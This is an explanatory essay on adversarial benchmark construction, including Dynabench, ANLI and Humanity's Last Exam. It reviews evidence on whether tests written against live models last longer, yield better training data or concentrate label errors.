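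In tasks with free-text answers, many wordings can be correct, so a program can't easily tell whether a person has fooled the model. Kiela and colleagues suggest either turning such tasks into multiple-choice questions with plausible wrong answers or asking the annotator whether the model's answer is good enough. The platform later offered the second option. This makes collection possible, but the annotator who judges the answer may gain from a model error, so independent checking matters even more.

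### How long the adversarial tests have lasted

ANLI is old enough to test whether such datasets last longer, as hoped. The table gives accuracy by round. Random guessing would score 33%. The first three models were trained on ANLI's training data, while OLMo 3 was given five worked examples in its prompt.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original paper | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
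| XLNet, original paper | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 55.5% |
| RoBERTa, original paper | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 55.7% |
| OLMo 3 32B, November 2026 | 75.0% | 64.4% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

The 2021 paper states that the best models could not score above 50% on rounds 2 and 3, which is correct except for XLNet's 50.7%. General-purpose language models did worse. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the model closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best score on round 3, while its smaller versions did no better than guessing.

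Six years later, the best published average in the study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis was 77.9%, by Grok 4.7. Qwen3.8-27B reached 75.2% and GPT-4o 71.4%. Grok's figure is approximate because it covers only the first 400 items of each task. The top five models were spread over 16 points, so ANLI still separated them and was not saturated in the sense that Akhtar and colleagues measure. Smaller models are further behind. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models of up to 30 billion parameters. The best scored 66.8 on round 3 (F1 averaged over the three labels) and 68.5 F1 on the adversarial question answering data from Dynabench's first round.

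Models reached the human score on GLUE in about a year, so ANLI has lasted much longer. But a benchmark can also last because few people are trying to beat it. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that after GPT-3 no paper announcing a major language model reported an NLI score. In their own tests, even Llama 3.1 405B did not exceed 70% on round 3 of ANLI. Neither of the 2026 studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so the scores above are a lower bound on what models can now do. Unlike RoBERTa in 2020, most of the recent models also had no special training on ANLI, and they might score higher with it.

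There is better evidence that ANLI contains fewer shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the test items, which leaves many of them unanswerable for a person, and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

Qwen3.8-27B kept 63% of its advantage on MultiNLI but only 29% on ANLI. Its accuracy fell from 89% to roughly 68% on MultiNLI and from 75% to roughly 45% on ANLI. Seven of the eight language models showed this contrast. The exception was Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned before answering, which kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. ANLI's passages are longer than MultiNLI's, so how people collected the data may not explain the whole difference.

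The researchers also tested the models on 316 new items to isolate the effect of the cues. Some items imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. All eight models kept more of their advantage on the items that imitated MultiNLI's style.

However, ANLI still has shortcuts. A RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, less than three points below the version that was also given the passages. Nie and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of how difficult the test was. The results also mean that the models of 2020 gained almost nothing from the passages in those two rounds, and that cues in the hypotheses still raised accuracy about ten points above guessing.

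A second case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a static benchmark of 2,500 public questions on academic subjects, from mathematics to Biblical Hebrew. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, recruited nearly 1,000 subject experts to write the questions. Before submitting a question, each contributor tried it on several leading models, and the system rejected it if the models answered correctly. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, which experts with graduate degrees then reviewed in two stages. HLE used live models once, as a filter, with no later rounds against stronger ones.

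HLE's $500,000 in prizes comes to $200 per public question, far more than ANLI cost per example. HLE also fits a prediction in the 2021 paper that crowd workers would find it harder to fool models and that experts would become essential. Kiela and colleagues had linguists in mind, but HLE needed mathematicians and chemists.

When Humanity's Last Exam launched, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the questions without images, and the best model, o3-mini, scored 13.4%. Phan and colleagues note that the scores were low partly by design, because the filter had removed questions that models could already answer, and that small gains near zero mean little. They still thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* earlier in 2026 with 55.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%.

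The top score on HLE rose by about 42 points in under two years, while the best published ANLI average rose by about 22 points in six years. People wrote both tests against live models, so adversarial collection alone doesn't make a benchmark last. The two differ in too many other ways to say what does, but attention is a likely factor, because independent testers follow HLE from one new model to the next and developers have largely ignored ANLI. ANLI's record is consistent with the hope that adversarial datasets "may also last longer", but it would look much the same if neglect were the main cause.

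### What became of the platform's goals

The 2021 paper ends with three aims: to let anyone run a task, to score models live on many measures, and to go beyond English text. Facebook AI (2021) met the first aim in September 2021 by opening the platform to outside researchers through a tool called Dynatask. Once a requested task is approved, the researcher chooses its datasets and measures, adds models and passages, and starts collecting data. Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022), in *Dynatask*, report that most earlier tasks had taken months of programming to add, whereas a short configuration file was now enough. By then the platform had 24 tasks and 559,229 examples, about twice as many examples as the 2021 paper reported for the first four tasks.

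Dynaboard, the scoring system mentioned above, met the second aim. It measures accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and combines them into one ranking, the Dynascore. Accuracy (or the task's equivalent) carries half the weight by default, but users can change this. The fairness measure is a crude one that swaps words such as "he" and "they", or names associated with different ethnic groups, and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. On one question answering leaderboard that Thrush and colleagues reproduce, a dummy system that always returns the whole passage has the highest fairness score, though its F1 score of 6 leaves it last overall. Ma and colleagues anticipated such problems and preferred an imperfect measure to none.

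The third aim had more mixed success. Researchers used the platform to collect adversarial questions about images. The largest multilingual project, a translation competition with over 10,000 language pairs, used Dynabench to host and score models but did not collect data there. DataPerf, a project for comparing datasets, had participants upload training files instead of writing examples against a model. Much of the platform's growth therefore came from hosting competitions, which was useful but did not test the original idea.

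Meta handed the platform to MLCommons, an engineering consortium, in 2022. In 2023, the update from Contextual AI described the platform as "still going strong" and its adversarial datasets as far from solved, but Kiela co-wrote the update, so this is not an outside assessment. Recent use of the data looks more static. The November 2026 studies used the three original ANLI rounds and question answering data from 2020, and neither used the fourth NLI round, which began with the platform's launch.

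## Experiments and proofs on whether adversarial collection works

Kiela and colleagues also raise four scientific objections to their own method. The examples may be unnatural, annotators may fixate on one model's faults, a test designed against current models may suit later ones poorly, and writing examples against a live model may not produce better training data. They had limited evidence on these points in 2021, but over the next two years some of them and other researchers ran experiments to test them.

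### Unnatural questions

Kiela and colleagues concede that unnatural data is "a real risk". Crowd workers already write for pay rather than to communicate, and a bonus for fooling a model could make their sentences even less natural. They propose mixing adversarial examples with ordinary ones, preferably text that people wrote for other purposes. They cite Bartolo and colleagues (2020), who found that training on adversarial questions alone made models worse at ordinary questions, while training on both kinds did not.

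In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) measured how much questions change when people write them to fool a model. They randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups. One tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a model of similar design, and the third wrote questions with no model responding. All three groups wrote five questions per passage, and the passages came from the same pool of Wikipedia article openings, each 100 words long. Workers earned $0.75 for five questions and another $0.15 for each one that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. The study involved 984 workers, lasted seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

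Workers wrote different questions when they had a model to fool. In a sample of 1,130 standard questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". Among the same number of questions that had fooled BERT, the counts were 50 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers learned to ask about other things. Some ignored an instruction not to ask about the passage as a piece of text, and one asked for the number "one digit less than the largest number". A test made of such questions covers less of what people ordinarily ask and leaves out much of what the target model does well.

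### Adversarial examples as training data

Kiela and colleagues had mixed evidence on whether adversarial collection produces better training data. Replacing SNLI and MultiNLI examples with the same number of ANLI examples had improved NLI models, but a related method had shown no general benefit, and they called for more research. The randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues is a cleaner test. They built three training sets of 11,300 questions each, taking the same number from each passage. The first set held only questions that had fooled BERT. The second held a random selection from the same writers, including questions that BERT had answered correctly. The third held standard questions.

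The table gives the percentage of answers that RoBERTa got exactly right after training on each set. The bottom row gives averages of the study's separate scores.

| Test questions | Standard training set | Random adversarial set | Only questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, written against RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial, written against BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
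| Adversarial, written against BiDAF, an older model | 40.0 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| DROP (numerical reasoning) | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Average of 12 other datasets, including the last three | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |

Training on questions that had fooled BERT raised RoBERTa's scores on adversarial tests by 6 to 10 points but lowered them on 11 of the 12 other datasets. The exception was DROP, whose creators had also collected questions against a model. BERT showed the same pattern. It scored 35.1% on BioASQ after standard training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it.

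Most of the loss seems to come from discarding the questions the target model got right. RoBERTa lost only 1.3 points on average when trained on the random adversarial set, compared with 5.9 when trained on the set of successful attacks. Mixing in ordinary data helped further. When Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 ordinary examples to each set, the random adversarial questions still gave RoBERTa a lead of 7 to 9 points on the adversarial tests, while its scores elsewhere fell by an average of 0.7 points. BERT's scores elsewhere fell by nearly two points. These results support the advice to mix fairly well, but they don't support the hope that adversarial data makes models more robust in general.

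That study covered a single round. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), by Wallace, Williams and colleagues, including Kiela, ran 20. To make that many rounds feasible, it reduced NLI to ten paragraphs and two labels, entailed or not. In each round, three groups of workers wrote 550 hypotheses each: one with no model, one against a model that never changed, and one against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The final test used about 1,000 hypotheses that NLI researchers had written about the same ten paragraphs without a model.

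Standard data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but then its accuracy leveled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value for money.

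They also report fewer shortcuts in the third group's data. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 75.4% on the standard data and 69.7% on the third group's. But the more common label made up 58.5% of the standard data and 54.6% of the third group's, so the classifier's advantage over always guessing that label fell only from about 17 points to about 15.

The two studies are mostly compatible, although their results look opposed. Kaushik and colleagues covered only the early rounds, when standard data also led in Wallace and colleagues' longer study. Wallace and colleagues also kept the examples that the model had answered correctly and started from a model trained on ordinary NLI data, the two choices that limited the damage in the RoBERTa comparison. The studies differ most in their tests. Kaushik and colleagues tested on unfamiliar sources, while Wallace and colleagues used paragraphs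 for which each model had seen roughly 700 training examples. When Wallace and colleagues tested on HANS and MultiNLI instead, none of the three training sets improved on the starting model. Many rounds can therefore teach a model a small domain more thoroughly, but nobody has tested whether the same would happen across thousands of paragraphs.

### Models outside the loop

Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that a test "obviously" can't account for models that don't exist yet. They suggest using several target models of different designs, assuming that good models have similar weak points.

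Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, consider it a serious defect that selecting examples one model gets wrong rewards other models for being different, whether or not they are better. Suppose models A and B each fail 200 of 1,000 items, and the organisers keep only the items that A fails. A scores 0%, while B scores 80% if its errors are independent of A's. A third model that fails 400 of the original 1,000, again independently, scores 60% and beats A, though it makes twice as many errors.

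Using both A and B as targets only partly fixes this. If the organisers keep every item that either model fails, the test has 360 items, and A and B tie with 160 right each, or 44%. But a new model C with the same failure rate and independent errors scores 80%. A developer could exploit this gap, for instance by avoiding the training data that the targets used. Bowman and Dahl are more favourable to adversarial competitions, in which every system is a target and the organisers compare how hard each was for people to fool.

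How much this matters depends on how much real models' errors overlap. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested it with 18 target models, mostly by automatic filtering, which needs no human writers. For each target, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the items in an existing test set, then removed the items that most of the classifiers got right. They did this for SNLI, MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

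The filtered tests were harder for almost every model. Most models scored 80 to 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none exceeded 45% on the version filtered with the strongest target. The rankings also changed with the choice of target, partly because the scores were bunched just above chance, so a few items can change the order. More worryingly, a model usually lost several places, and never gained any, when it and the target were built from the same pretrained model.

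Phang and colleagues also looked at tests that people had written against live models. On rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, models trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI mostly scored around chance, but RoBERTa, the target, scored markedly below it. ANLI's original results fit this pattern. RoBERTa beat XLNet by six points on round 1, where the target was BERT, but trailed it by two points on round 2 and four on round 3. Being the target therefore lowers a model's score, but by far less than in the example with independent errors, because models of that period failed on many of the same items, as Kiela and colleagues had assumed. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about people's attacks because these human-written tests had only two usable target models.

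The results for training data are better. Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, which had not been a target, on their three datasets. It scored 83.1% with the standard data and 85.8% with the data from the retrained target. About half of the original advantage carried over to this new model.

### The case for better static tests

Bowman and Dahl accept most of the Dynabench diagnosis. But they hold that finding examples that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test, and they set out four criteria that a static benchmark could meet directly:

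1. A higher score should be strong evidence of greater skill at the task. The test therefore has to cover the full range of language in its domain and contain no shortcut to a near-human score.
2. The labels should be correct, with some fair way of handling items on which careful people disagree.
3. The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference between models that matters.
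4. The test should not reward harmful social biases. Extra test sets for particular biases could accompany the main score.

Adversarial collection does badly on the first criterion, as the missing "when" questions illustrate. Bowman and Dahl are less fair to it on the third, statistical power, because they recommend harder items as one of two ways to increase power. The other is to collect more items, which is expensive. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as one from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes many more test items. Bowman and Dahl estimate a hundred times as many, though the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives about twelve times. By their estimate, 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

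They also admit that no current benchmark for a broad language task meets all four criteria. Their suggestions, such as having experts fill gaps in crowdsourced data or paying workers extra to avoid overused words, had been tested only in small trials. The objection to adversarial tests is sound, but in 2021 the static alternative was no better proven.

### Annotators who chase one model's faults

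If annotators concentrate on the latest model's weakness, the next model may improve there but lose an ability that earlier models had. Kiela and colleagues propose guarding against this by testing models on data from every past round. They also claim that annotators will fix any model bias "in the limit", meaning after many rounds. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) examined that claim mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*.

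In their model, developers can always train a classifier that errs on at most a share ε of the current data. Annotators then find everything that it gets wrong. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The first classifier errs on at most ε of the starting data.
2. The organisers build a new dataset, half of it starting data and half the first classifier's errors. The second classifier errs on at most ε of the whole, and so on at most 2ε of either half.
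3. The next dataset has three equal parts: the starting data and the errors of each earlier classifier. The third classifier errs on at most 3ε of any part.
4. The three classifiers vote on each case.

The vote fails only where at least two of them are wrong. The second errs on at most 2ε of the first one's errors, which make up at most ε of all cases, so those two fail together on at most 2ε². The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third, and 6ε² for the second and third:

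error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

With ε = 5%, three rounds lower the guaranteed error from 5% to 2.75%. This assumes the starting data resembles the cases of interest, and the bound is looser if it doesn't. If ε is above about 9%, 11ε² is larger than ε, so the guarantee is no improvement on the first classifier.

Shirali and colleagues then prove that in some cases the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds follow. In their example, each early classifier makes a new set of mistakes plus a small set that all of them share. The shared mistakes are such a small part of what annotators return that the next classifier can repeat them and still stay within its allowed error of ε. Every dataset in the proof includes the errors from all earlier rounds, so keeping data from old rounds does not guarantee that models eventually stop making mistakes.

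This result has limited practical importance. At ε = 5%, the error floor is about 0.03%, or one case in 3,200, which few benchmark organisers would mind. The bounds also leave room for later rounds to reduce error by a factor of 88, from the 2.75% that three rounds guarantee to that floor. A worst-case bound does not show how often the worst case occurs, or that dynamic collection does worse than static collection, and in this theory dynamic collection does better.

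The theory assumes that annotators find every error and that all labels are correct, which favors the method because neither is true in practice. It also assumes that ε stays fixed from round to round. This works against the method, since benchmarks are supposed to encourage the invention of better models, which would lower ε. The theory evaluates a benchmark only by the models that come out of it, not by whether it ranks models fairly.

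Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10 and SNLI to see whether stalling happens outside the proof. They trained one model, kept only the items it got right so that a perfect score was possible, and then trained a new model each round with extra weight on earlier errors. In 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the average error of the models' combined vote levelled off above zero. Runs that resembled the constructed worst case tended to end with more errors (correlations of 0.46 and 0.68). The simulations used very small networks and no human annotators, so they suggest that stalling is plausible but don't show that it would affect a project like Dynabench.

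Running the three-round procedure three times and combining the results lowers the guaranteed error to the order of ε³. This takes nine rounds of annotation, and Shirali and colleagues doubt that more elaborate designs would be practical.

### Wrong and disputed labels

Their result on label errors matters more in practice. No model can learn random labels, so items that have them keep turning up among the errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no items have random labels, and a model gets 5% of the other 900 wrong. It fails on 45 of those and on about 50 of the random ones. The random items therefore go from 10% of the pool to about 53% of what annotators return.

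Dynabench has people confirm each error, a step missing from the theory that should remove many bad labels. Confirmation works less well on items where reasonable people disagree. Phang and colleagues found that when SNLI and MultiNLI were filtered using a stronger target model, the original annotators had agreed less on the remaining items. Such items can be useful if the scoring allows for disagreement, which plain accuracy does not.

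Humanity's Last Exam, a recent benchmark, accepted only questions that leading models failed. A question with a wrong answer key will nearly always pass such a filter. If 5% of the 70,000 attempted questions had wrong keys, about 3,500 of the roughly 13,000 questions sent to expert review would have been bad. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, so the review was not designed to catch every wrong key.

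FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, found published evidence against the official answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It blamed the incentive used to build the exam, according to *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (bohaska, 2025). Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later ran its own checks and estimated the error rate at 18%.

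Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been faulty. The auditors used models' answers to help find and repair errors, which may have biased the corrections towards those answers, although human experts made the final decisions. Nobody has built a version of the exam without the adversarial filter, so the share of errors it caused is unknown.

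Bowman and Dahl's answer is to have several people label each item. Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems disagrees for benchmarks in general. Its *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* states that when annotators are unreliable, the best policy is to collect only one noisy label per item. That advice probably doesn't apply well to adversarial tests, where the selection of items concentrates wrong labels.

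Much of the newer work on dynamic benchmarks addresses a different problem from Dynabench, that of models being tested on items they saw in training. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) defines a dynamic benchmark as a dataset plus a procedure that alters it over time to avoid this. Such a procedure can protect a test from leaked answers, but it doesn't need annotators who try to fool a model. *DeepFact* (2026), which concerns the factual accuracy of AI research agents, instead proposes repeatedly auditing the labels and revising the answer key. Adversarial tests especially need such audits because each round can introduce new errors.
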